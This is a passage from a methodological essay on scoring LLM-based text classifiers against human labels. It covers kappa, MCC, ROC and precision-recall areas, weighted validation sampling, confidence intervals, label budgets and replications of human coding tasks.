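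The argument is also incomplete for comparing collections, the task it was meant to address. If error rates are the same in both collections, any J above 0 puts them in the right order once there are enough documents, and a researcher who knows J can divide by it. A small J is a problem because it shrinks the difference between the collections, which chance variation can then hide. The amount of chance variation also depends on the judge. The share q of n documents that a judge flags has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n), so for a given number of documents, whether a small difference stands out depends on J / √(q(1 − q)). In the first case, this ratio is 1.55 for Judge A and 1.53 for Judge B, nearly a tie. In the second, it is 0.88 for Judge A and 1.02 for Judge B. To tell apart two models with violation rates near 20%, Judge B would need about a quarter fewer responses than Judge A,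 which was supposed to be the right choice.

Balanced accuracy came out ahead even though the simulation includes chance variation, but much of its 13.5-point lead over F1 may come from rejecting judges that nobody would consider using. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's recall and false positive rate uniformly from 0 to 1. Half of such judges do worse than guessing, and seven scenarios in eight contain at least one of them. F1 can be quite high even for a useless judge that flags nearly everything. A researcher usually chooses between LLMs that all do much better than chance, with specificities of, say, 0.95 and 0.97, and none of the follow-up runs restricted the error rates to such a range. In the runs that varied the number of responses per model, the lead over F1 was typically only 2 to 5 points. The setup is also unclear, since the main text gives 200 responses per model and 800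 reference labels, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results.

J is independent of prevalence only if the reference labels are perfect. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that J and recall both vary with prevalence once the reference contains errors. If the human coder has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and the coder's mistakes are unrelated to the LLM's, the classifier's measured balanced accuracy would be 0.83 at 50% prevalence but 0.62 at 1%. At 1%, most of the documents that the coder marked yes would be false alarms. The LLM would correctly leave most of those unflagged, but they would be counted as misses.

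### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, which equals accuracy. Pe is the agreement expected if each labeller kept their own share of yes answers but assigned them at random. At 1% prevalence, the classifier flags 5.75% of documents, so chance agreement is 0.0575 × 0.01 + 0.9425 × 0.99 = 93.4%. Observed agreement is 94.9%, so kappa is 0.015 / 0.066 = 0.22. At 50% prevalence, the same recall and specificity give a chance agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0.75.

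Kappa gives no credit for easy negatives, so an LLM that always answers no has a kappa of 0 at any prevalence. But fixed verbal scales for kappa don't work across concepts. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of university lecture notes, reproduces Landis and Koch's widely used scale, which labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". The classifier would get all three labels between the first and last rows of the table.

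In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two "paradoxes" of kappa, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) uses to compare alternatives to it. The first is that kappa can be low when observed agreement is high. Suppose two coders agree on 900 of 1,000 documents. If each says yes to 500 documents and they share 450 of those, kappa is 0.80. If each says yes to 50 and they share none, kappa is −0.05. The second is that, at the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when the coders say yes at different rates. If one coder says yes to 50 documents and the other says yes to those 50 plus 100 more, they again agree on 900, but kappa is 0.46.

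Both results make sense if the concept is rare and the researcher mainly cares about the positives. Two coders who never agree on a positive haven't shown that they can recognise the concept, while two who share all 50 positives have shown at least some agreement about it. Several of the proposed remedies lose this information. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa is 2 × Po − 1, so it is 0.80 in all three examples. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, partly because it stays closer to observed agreement when most documents fall in one category, but it is 0.90 for the coders who share no positives. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on positives and on negatives separately, which gives 0 and 0.95 for the same pair and describes the situation much better.

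Agreement on positives is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is F1. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, pointed this out and showed that kappa approaches the same value as the number of negatives grows. The reason is visible once kappa is in counts:

kappa = 2 × (TP × TN − FP × FN) / ((TP + FP) × (FP + TN) + (TP + FN) × (FN + TN))

When TN is far larger than the other three counts, the terms in kappa's formula that don't contain TN hardly matter. TN then cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving 2TP / ((TP + FP) + (TP + FN)), which is F1. Evans (2025) demonstrates this in *F-measure* with 227 true positives and 81 errors. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 true negatives and rises towards the F1 of 0.849 as Evans adds more true negatives.

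Evans kept the number of false alarms fixed while adding negatives, but in the classifier's collections false alarms grow with the negatives. F1 and kappa therefore fall together, and the gap between them narrows from 0.115 at 50% prevalence to 0.013 at 1%. For a rare concept, a paper that reports both is giving nearly the same number twice. The similarity is most useful when nobody can count the negatives, for example when coders mark passages of any length inside a document, because F1 between two coders can still be computed and kappa cannot.

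### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MCC is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the LLM's labels and the reference labels, with yes as 1 and no as 0:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that MCC is high only if the classifier does well on both positives and negatives. In their strongest example, 91 patients are sick and 9 are healthy, and a classifier labels 90 of the sick patients and all 9 healthy ones as sick. Accuracy is 0.90 and F1 is 0.95, but MCC is −0.03.

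In that example the positives are the majority. Chicco and Jurman also give an example with a rare positive class, in which the classifier finds 2 of 11 sick patients and raises one false alarm. F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31, both low, so F1 is not misleading there. Their objection to F1 therefore matters for a common concept, such as the "Descriptive" class in Tai and Li's summit statements, and much less for the typical rare one. With many true negatives, MCC approaches √(precision × recall), the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, so MCC is somewhat higher than F1 when precision and recall are far apart, as in the last row of the table.

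MCC depends on prevalence, despite its reputation for handling imbalance well. In the table, it falls from 0.76 to 0.32. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, warns that precision, accuracy and F1 depend on prevalence but describes MCC as a robust metric addressing class imbalance. Foody adds that, with an imperfect reference, a classifier no better than a coin toss can have a fairly high MCC. MCC is also undefined if the LLM flags nothing, and Chicco and Jurman propose setting it to 0 in that case.

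It does have one property that its defenders don't usually mention. With p as prevalence and q as the flagged share,

MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Among judges tested at the same prevalence, MCC gives the same ranking as J / √(q(1 − q)), which determines whether a small difference between two collections can be distinguished from chance. If the error rates are the same in both collections, MCC squared is the value of an LLM label relative to a perfect one for detecting such a difference. For the classifier, this square is 0.33 at 5% prevalence and 0.10 at 1%, so at 1% prevalence, 10,000 LLM labels are about as useful as 1,000 perfect ones for detecting a small difference.

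### Areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves

All the measures so far describe the classifier at one cut-off. If the LLM gives each document a score, researchers can plot the results at every cut-off as a curve. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. The area under this curve (the ROC area) is the probability that a random positive document scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 at any prevalence. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and guessing gives an area equal to the prevalence.

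Saito and Rehmsmeier argued that ROC curves mislead readers when positives are rare. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the same point on its ROC curve in both settings, one classifier found half of the positives, but it raised 160 false alarms in the first setting and 1,600 in the second. Its precision was about 75% in the first and 25% in the second, a difference that shows on the precision-recall curve but not on the ROC curve.

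They also re-tested five tools that search for genes, on 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest ROC area, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had the highest precision-recall area, 0.106, compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro. Even MiRFinder was a poor guide to which candidates were real, which its ROC area does not show.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that a reader who knows the prevalence can work out the precision at any point on the ROC curve. In their simulations, the same point on the curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. As they varied the imbalance, the ROC area stayed constant but the precision-recall area changed a great deal. Subtracting the baseline from the precision-recall area,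 or dividing by it, did not remove the effect. For readers who care mainly about the top of the ranking, they suggest measuring the ROC area only up to a false positive rate of, say, 0.1. That partial area separated two classifiers that had the same full ROC area.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out what the two areas measure. Place a cut-off at the score of each positive document in turn. Then

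ROC area = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR / share flagged)

The precision-recall area divides by the share of documents flagged, so it gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where that share is small. Putting two misordered neighbouring documents in the right order raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. Neither weighting has to do with rarity as such. McDermott and colleagues found 424 publications claiming that the precision-recall area is the better measure under imbalance, 167 of them without a citation. Of the other 257, 135 cited no paper that makes the claim.

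They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are a serious problem and the top of the ranking matters most, as in document retrieval, and the ROC area when misses are a serious problem or the classifier's use is not yet known. They also warn that if one part of the data has many more positives than another, choosing models by precision-recall area favours improvements in the part with more positives. A researcher who pools party manifestos with tweets could end up with a model tuned to whichever source mentions the concept more often.

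Both sides, I think it is fair to say, are answering different questions.

 The ROC area describes a classifier across collections, and the precision-recall area describes what a reader would find in one collection.

Many LLM coding projects have no ROC curve because the LLM answers only yes or no. Some papers report an "AUC" anyway. With a single cut-off, the area under the two straight lines joining the one ROC point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, the formula that *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification* gives for AUC. This is balanced accuracy, so an "AUC" of 0.875 for yes-or-no labels can occur with a precision of 0.14.

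### Matching the score to the use

Someone who wants to find documents needs precision and recall at the prevalence of the collection they will search. For each true document they find, they must read an average of 1/precision flagged documents, which for the classifier is 1.25 at 20% prevalence and 7.2 at 1%. If they need a single score, F_β with a weight chosen beforehand is the most suitable. Balanced accuracy is the least suitable because it is the same at both prevalences.

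No single score is enough for counting how many documents contain a concept. The share of documents flagged matches the true prevalence when misses and false alarms cancel, which for this classifier happens at 20% prevalence, where F1 is only 0.80. At 1% prevalence it flags 5.75% of documents, nearly six times too many. Recall and specificity have to be reported separately, because any correction of the count for the LLM's errors starts from them. When comparing prevalence between two collections, J gives the factor by which the LLM's errors shrink the difference, and MCC shows how much larger the sample has to be.

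Comparing classifiers on the same documents removes differences in prevalence, but a different classifier can score best in a collection where the concept is rarer. Publishing each classifier's recall and specificity lets readers recompute precision or F1 for their own prevalence, as long as their documents are similar. Balanced accuracy is most useful for comparing results from datasets with different prevalences, though errors in the reference labels can still affect the comparison.

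When the question is whether an LLM can stand in for a human coder, neither is obviously the reference, so the score should not depend on which one is chosen. F1 stays the same, as *RLIMS-P* notes for two human annotators, because swapping the roles only swaps precision and recall. Kappa and MCC also stay the same, but balanced accuracy changes. In the advocacy example, it is 0.87 with the human labels as the reference and 0.72 with the LLM's. Kappa's dependence on prevalence also matters less here, because two human coders can label the same documents, which gives a comparison kappa at the same prevalence. A kappa of 0.55 between the LLM and a coder is poor if two coders reach 0.80 on those documents, but good if they reach 0.50.

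## Choosing which documents humans label, and how uncertain the scores are

Researchers calculate these scores from a validation sample. If the concept is rare, a random sample contains few positives, so many researchers pick documents that are more likely to be positive. Scores from such a sample can differ greatly from the scores for the whole collection, even if every human label is correct.

### Three ways to draw the sample

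Suppose an LLM labels 10,000 documents for one concept and flags 500, and a researcher can afford 100 human labels.

In a simple random sample, every document has the same chance of selection. Apart from chance variation, the sample's confusion matrix has the same proportions as the collection's, so the scores need no adjustment. Precision, recall and F1 are ratios, so their estimates are slightly biased in small samples, but *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) notes that they converge to the true values as the sample grows. However, the LLM would have flagged only about 5 of the 100 documents, far too few to estimate precision.

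In a sample stratified by the LLM's label, the researcher draws separately from the flagged and unflagged documents, for example 50 from each. If the LLM flags 5% of all documents, this sample contains ten times as many flagged documents as a random sample of the same size would on average.

In an enriched sample, the researcher starts from documents already known to be positive, perhaps from an earlier project, and adds negatives.

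| Design | Correct without weights | Needs weights | What the weights require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | All scores | None | Nothing |
| Stratified by the LLM's label | Precision | Recall, specificity, balanced accuracy, accuracy, F1, kappa | The number of documents the LLM flagged |
| Enriched with known positives | Recall, specificity, balanced accuracy | Precision, accuracy, F1, kappa | The prevalence in the collection |

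The LLM has labelled every document, so researchers know exactly how many it flagged. They are usually trying to find the prevalence, which an enriched sample can't provide.

### The stratified sample in numbers

The researcher labels 50 flagged documents and finds 35 positives, then labels 50 unflagged documents and finds 2. Each flagged document in the sample represents 500 / 50 = 10 flagged documents in the collection, and each unflagged one represents 9,500 / 50 = 190 unflagged documents.

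| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled sample | 35 | 15 | 2 | 48 |
| Documents that each one stands for | 10 | 10 | 190 | 190 |
| Estimate for the collection | 350 | 150 | 380 | 9,120 |

| Score | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.95 |
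| Specificity | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Recall looks nearly perfect without weights but is below 50% with them. The sample contained one in 10 flagged documents but only one in 190 unflagged ones, so it underrepresented misses, which are all unflagged. Precision is the same in both columns because it uses only flagged documents, which all have the same weight. Accuracy is higher with weights because most of the collection is unflagged negatives, which the LLM classified correctly.

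The weighted recall is correct on average but very uncertain. If the researcher had found one miss instead of two, the estimate would be 350 / 540 = 0.65. With three misses it would be 0.38, and with none it would be 1.

Labeling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged documents improves the estimate of precision much more than the estimate of recall. With 100 labels, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of precision is about 0.20 if the documents are chosen at random and 0.06 with the even split. For recall, it only falls from about 0.18 to 0.17, because misses make up 4% of the unflagged documents, so a sample of 50 contains about two.

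With an enriched sample of the same collection, the problem is estimating precision instead of recall. If the weighted estimates are exactly right, 50 typical positives and 50 typical negatives would give about 24 true positives, 26 misses and 1 false alarm. Recall would correctly be 0.48, but the raw precision would be 0.96 and the raw F1 0.64. A researcher who knew that the collection held 730 positives could correct for the enrichment, but each false alarm would then represent about 185 documents, so the corrected precision would be 0.65 with one false alarm, 1 with none and 0.49 with two.

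Known positives also have to be typical, since recall depends on the mix of open and indirect cases. A keyword search would probably find mostly open cases, so the recall estimate would be too high. Collot and colleagues consider a balanced set ideal for measuring a judge. However, they warn that adding extra positives can shift the distribution artificially and that discarding negatives wastes expensive labels.

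In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people coded 200 open-ended responses for a category that the LLM assigned to 10.3% of all responses. The researchers chose 100 at random, 55 that a draft prompt had placed in the category, and 45 that it had not. They warn that selecting on an LLM label can inflate agreement, so they also report results for the random half alone. That half had only 9 to 13 positives per rater, and its confidence intervals were wide. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports 92.4% agreement on 2,959 labels from a sample that deliberately included more positives, and states that this figure does not describe accuracy in the population.

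Weighting each document by one over its probability of selection would let such studies use all of their labels. This works for any design in which those probabilities are known and none is zero. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) gave short documents a selection probability of 0.0384 and long ones 0.00715, so a short document counts as 26 and a long one as 140. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) stratifies documents into six groups by the votes of three LLMs, from three yes votes to three no votes. Groups like these can separate doubtful documents from clear ones, which a single yes-or-no label can't do.

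### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers faced the same problem when they evaluated screening tests. Patients who test positive usually get a biopsy or another definitive test, while those who test negative usually don't. Calculating sensitivity (recall) only from patients who had the definitive test overestimates it. This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983.

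*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction assumes the untested patients in each group have cancer at the same rate as the tested ones. That gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, for a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%. This is the same calculation as the weighting above, with biopsies in place of human labels.

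The correction is valid only if nothing except the scan result affected who had a biopsy. This assumption fails if doctors also ordered biopsies because of worrying symptoms. For document labeling, a researcher can satisfy it by drawing documents at random within the flagged and unflagged groups, but not by searching the unflagged documents for likely misses. If people read only the flagged documents, the sample can't contain any misses, so the correction can't estimate how many there were.

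Cronin and Vickers mainly argue that the correction becomes unreliable when a study finds few false negatives. In their example, going from two missed cancers to one raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They found the same weakness in a published study of a human papillomavirus test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have cut it to 70%. By contrast, a heart-scan study with 32 false negatives was stable. Its sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40.

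They also simulated a screening programme with 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had the disease. The screening test's true ROC area was 0.75. When every patient had the definitive test, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.73 and 0.77. When only 10% had it, mostly patients with high scores, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, about as imprecise as estimates from a study of 100 fully tested patients. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

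### Intervals for precision and recall

A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with a sample. If researchers drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The percentage that contain it is called coverage.

The width of an interval for recall depends on the number of positives in the sample, not the total number of documents. A random sample of 1,000 documents at 2% prevalence holds about 20 positives. If the LLM flags 16 of them, the observed recall is 0.80, but the 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.92. Accuracy on the same 1,000 documents would have a margin of error of only one or two percentage points. The width of an interval for precision depends on how many documents the LLM flagged.

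The interval from 0.58 to 0.92 is a Wilson interval, which works roughly as if the sample contained two extra successes and two extra failures. The textbook (Wald) interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would be 0.62 to 0.98 here. The Wald interval is unreliable when the true rate is high and positives are few. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a true recall of 0.95 and found that the Wald interval contained it only 66% of the time with 20 positives and 40% of the time with 10. With 10 positives, the LLM finds all of them in 60% of samples. The observed recall is then 1 and its estimated standard error is 0, so the interval is the single point 1, which excludes the true value.

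A bootstrap fails in the same way. It draws documents from the labelled sample with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. If the LLM caught every positive in the sample, recall is 1 each time and the interval has zero width. In Anglin's simulation, the bootstrap's coverage was 66% with 20 positives and 38% with 10. Three other methods were much more reliable: Wilson, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval (which is somewhat wide), and Agresti-Coull, which adds two successes and two failures before applying the Wald formula. Anglin recommends Agresti-Coull as the default because it is simple.

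These methods assume that the documents are independent. Many collections contain several texts by each author, and an LLM may understand some authors better than others. Thirty posts by one author are then less informative than thirty posts by different authors. If ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between authors, and B is the number of texts per author, the variance grows by a factor of about

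1 + ρ × (B − 1)

With a within-author correlation of ρ = 0.1 and 50 positive texts per author, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so 400 positives are worth about 68 independent ones. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per author, an Agresti-Coull interval that ignored authors contained the true value about 65% of the time. It is therefore better to label a few texts from each of many authors than many texts from each of a few.

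In a stratified sample, the uncertainty has to be estimated separately for each group. In the worked example, the Wilson interval for the share of positives among unflagged documents (2 of 50) runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, or 105 to 1,280 misses in the collection. If the number of true positives is held at 350, recall could be between 0.21 and 0.77. A bootstrap would put the upper end for recall at 1, because about 13% of its samples would contain neither of the two misses and so give a recall of 1.

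### Intervals for F1

F1 isn't a simple proportion of documents, so the uncertainty formulas for precision and recall don't apply to it directly. Researchers mainly use the bootstrap, the delta method or Bayesian estimation instead.

The delta method estimates how much the cells of the confusion matrix vary by chance and multiplies this by how strongly the score responds to each cell. For F1 the result is short:

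variance of F1 ≈ F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1)² / (2m)

Here m is the number of documents that the LLM, the human coder or both marked yes. Like F1, the variance doesn't depend on the number of true negatives. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, use this fact to calculate a Wilson interval for TP / m, which is an ordinary proportion, and convert both ends to F1 with 2x / (1 + x). In their example, a classifier finds 77 of 87 suggestions in 833 posts from a software forum, with 44 false positives. F1 is 0.74, and because m is only 131, the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.80. In their simulations, the plain delta-method interval fell well short of 95% coverage in small samples, while the Wilson version stayed close to it.

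*Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) extended the delta method to several classes. With three equally common classes, coverage of the interval for macro-averaged F1 was 94% at 100 documents. With one class at 80% of documents and the other two at 10% each, coverage was 79% at 25 documents, 91% at 100 and 94% at 500. A sample of 100 contained only about 10 documents from each rare class. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the method works above 100 documents. For a concept with 1% prevalence, a sample would have to be much larger to contain as many documents from the rare class.

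*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Precision, Recall and F-Score, with Implication for Evaluation* (Goutte and Gaussier, 2005) uses Bayesian estimation. It calculates a probability distribution for the true score from the observed counts and a prior, which is an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. If the prior treats every recall as equally plausible, finding 16 of 20 positives gives a 95% range of 0.58 to 0.92, the same as the Wilson interval to two decimals. The F1 distributions for two prompts also give the probability that one has a higher F1 than the other. With few positives, though, the choice of prior affects the results.

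Anglin tested bootstrap confidence intervals for F1 at 10% prevalence. Their coverage rarely reached 90% with 30 to 100 documents, and was often below 95% with 100 to 300. Adding one document to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in nearly all conditions. The added documents have the most effect when the sample holds few positives, as intended, but adding two of each kind overcorrected. In a comparison of the bootstrap for simple proportions, this lowered coverage to as little as 25% in some small samples with a high true score.

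*Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* applies Takahashi and colleagues' method to F1 but still uses an unadjusted bootstrap, with 1,000 resamples, for every other score. That is reasonable for accuracy but risky for recall if a dataset has only a few relevant abstracts. In an informal search of psychology articles that used LLMs and reported these scores, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

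### How many labels

Marchant and Rubinstein show that the random sample needed to estimate recall to a given precision is proportional to 1 / prevalence, so rare concepts need many more labels. The sample needed to estimate accuracy doesn't depend directly on prevalence. Anglin's simulations give the number of positives needed for a 95% Agresti-Coull interval, and dividing that number by the prevalence gives the number of documents to label.

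| True recall | Margin | Positives needed | Documents at 24.5% prevalence | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | ±0.10 | 40 | 160 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 0.90 | ±0.05 | 145 | 590 | 2,900 | 14,500 |
| 0.80 | ±0.10 | 61 | 250 | 1,220 | 6,100 |
| 0.80 | ±0.05 | 245 | 1,000 | 4,900 | 24,500 |

Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, advise labelling 250 to 1,250 random texts. The column for 24.5%, the median prevalence in Pangakis and Wolken's 27 tasks, shows that this range is sensible for a typical concept in that set. If recall is 0.80, labelling 250 texts gives a margin of error of about 10 points, and labelling 1,000 gives about 5. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching add that concepts found in fewer than 1% of texts may need significantly more labels. At 1%, even 1,250 texts contain only 12 or 13 positives, and a classifier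 that finds 10 of 12 has an interval for recall from 0.55 to 0.95.

A sample large enough to estimate accuracy well can still be too small to estimate recall well. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) recommends a margin of one percentage point on accuracy. In the most cautious case, its formula gives a sample of about 9,600 labels for a very large collection. At 1% prevalence, that sample would include about 96 positives, and the recall estimate would still have a margin of about 8 points.

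Estimating precision takes far fewer labels than estimating recall. A researcher can sample only from the documents the classifier flagged, and 61 of them are enough to estimate a precision of 0.80 to within 10 percentage points, however rare the concept is. Most of the labelling budget for a rare concept therefore goes towards finding documents the classifier missed.

### Choosing documents adaptively

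Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, worked out how to spread a fixed labelling budget so that the estimate of F1 varies as little as possible. Let q be the probability that a document is positive. The best chance of selection is proportional to:

Flagged documents: √(q × (1 − F1)² + (1 − q) × F1² / 4)

Unflagged documents: √q × F1 / 2

The method never selects an unflagged document that is certain to be negative, since true negatives don't affect F1. The more likely an unflagged document is to be a miss, the more often the method selects it. In the worked example, q is 0.70 for flagged documents and 0.04 for unflagged ones, and F1 is 0.57. Each flagged document should then be about seven times as likely to enter the sample as each unflagged one. Since there are 19 times as many unflagged documents, the best split of 100 labels is about 27 flagged and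 73 unflagged, instead of 50 and 50. For recall alone, it is about 19 and 81. Even that split lowers the standard error of recall only from 0.17 to 0.14, because the classifier's yes-or-no label doesn't show which of the 9,500 unflagged documents are likely misses.

A score for each document helps much more, but the formula requires accurate probabilities and F1, which is the quantity being estimated. Sawade and colleagues used the classifier's own scores as probabilities. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, instead learn the probabilities while labelling. Their method starts with a batch of 10 documents, uses the labels to convert scores into probabilities, updates the estimate of F1 and the selection chances, and then draws a batch twice as large. Each label is still weighted by one over its document's chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein's method also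 updates the selection chances after each batch, and it works for other metrics, including balanced accuracy and MCC.

Poms and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers for 1,000 categories, each covering about 0.1% of the images. With 100 labels, the F1 estimate had a standard error of 0.07 (variance 0.005). With a random sample of 50,000 images, the standard error was 0.055 (variance 0.003). They found that a sample chosen for one classifier also worked fairly well for two similar ones, with at most double the mean squared error. A researcher comparing prompts may therefore not need a new sample for each prompt.

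The saving depends on the classifier ranking most of the misses fairly high. For rare categories, Poms and colleagues sample only from the top-scoring documents, starting with a pool three to six times as large as the number the classifier flagged. They acknowledge that this can undercount misses, but found the reduction in chance error worth it. The undercount is a mild form of verification bias, and it would be more serious for an LLM that gives its lowest score to indirect expressions of a concept. Researchers could get a score from an LLM by asking for an answer on a scale, or by asking the same question several times. Repeated answers may not separate documents well, though. When Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times, it gave the same answer every time for 85% of them.

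### Documents for tuning and documents for testing

A revised prompt may fit the quirks of the documents used to revise it, so Pangakis and Wolken report scores on a fresh set. Pangakis and colleagues let researchers re-score the first set to see how much a revision changed the labels, but they call this overfitting and don't accept the new scores as a measure of performance.

Chance alone can produce an apparent improvement. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts, each with a true recall of 0.80, on a sample with 20 positives. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest observed recall will average 0.93. With 245 positives, it would average about 0.84. Real prompts tend to make the same mistakes on the same documents, so the inflation is usually smaller. It is largest for rare concepts, where researchers are also most tempted to keep revising their prompts.

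McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, extend this to every choice researchers make by looking at scores, including the choice of LLM. They recommend three separate sets: a training set for prompt examples, a validation set for comparing LLMs and prompts, and a test set for scoring the final version once. Choosing a cut-off also counts as tuning. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* uses 70% of its human-labelled responses to set cut-offs and the other 30% only for the final evaluation.

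If the collection includes several texts by the same author, the researcher should split it by author, so that the test measures how well the LLM does on people whose writing wasn't used to adjust the prompt. Anglin makes an exception for projects that will only ever involve authors already in the collection.

When positives are scarce, splitting the labeled documents between tuning and testing leaves few positives for the test. An even split of a sample with 20 positives leaves 10. McLaren and colleagues suggest avoiding the split by giving the LLM the human coders' codebook unchanged. If the researcher also chose the LLM in advance, there is nothing to tune, and all the labels can go to the test.

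Revising the prompt after drawing a stratified sample also complicates the weighting. In *The As-If Machine*, the draft prompt determined which responses people read, but the final prompt produced the classifier's labels. The weights have to come from the draft prompt's groups, because those groups set each response's chance of selection. Even precision then needs weights, since the documents the final prompt flags can come from both groups. The simplest solution is to settle the prompt first and then use its labels to draw the test sample.

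## Replications of human coding across many tasks

In a replication, an LLM recodes texts that people coded for an earlier study, and researchers compare the two sets of labels. Because the human labels already exist, researchers can test many concepts cheaply. Pangakis and Wolken drew their 27 yes-or-no tasks from 11 articles in journals such as *PNAS* and the *American Political Science Review*. In one task, coders decided whether a Syrian death record described a targeted killing, and in another they decided whether a tweet criticised an academic paper. Research assistants had coded 11 of the tasks, experts 10 and crowd workers 6.

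GPT-4 received the original coders' instructions where these were available, and otherwise a quotation or paraphrase from the article. Every score comes from 1,000 texts that were not used to revise the prompt. Pangakis and Wolken ran GPT-4 in 2023, and the model is now several generations old, so its scores don't show how well current models perform. The variation between tasks is still informative, and the 2023 preprint by Pangakis and colleagues gives the quartiles.

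| Score | Lowest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.674 | 0.808 | 0.850 | 0.905 | 0.981 |
| Precision | 0.033 | 0.472 | 0.650 | 0.809 | 0.957 |
| Recall | 0.250 | 0.631 | 0.829 | 0.899 | 0.982 |
| F1 | 0.059 | 0.557 | 0.707 | 0.830 | 0.969 |

The interquartile range across tasks was 10 percentage points for accuracy and 34 for precision. Nine tasks had precision or recall below 0.5, and three of those had both below 0.5. Eight tasks had both above 0.7.

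At the median prevalence of 24.5%, always answering no gives an accuracy of 0.755, less than 10 points below the median accuracy of 0.85. Always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.39, well below the median of 0.71. The medians happen to be consistent with one another, so a single hypothetical task can illustrate them. If coders marked 245 of 1,000 texts as positive, a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.65 would mean that GPT-4 flagged 313 texts, about 203 correctly and 110 wrongly, and missed 42 positives, for an accuracy of 0.85.

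Recall was higher than precision in 20 of the 27 tasks, so in those tasks GPT-4 flagged more texts than the coders did. Pangakis and Wolken therefore suggest using an LLM as a first filter, with people reading everything it flags. That would suit many of their tasks, but in a quarter of them recall was 0.631 or lower, so the filter would miss more than a third of the positives.

### Rare concepts and badly labelled ones

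A low F1 can come from poor labelling or from rarity, and the summary figures don't separate the two. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, published GPT-4's scores on 14 of the tasks one by one. The prevalence of each concept follows from the other scores:

prevalence = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The table applies this to eight of the tasks. The last column gives the F1 each task would have at the median prevalence of 24.5% if its recall and specificity stayed the same.

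| Task | Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 at 24.5% |
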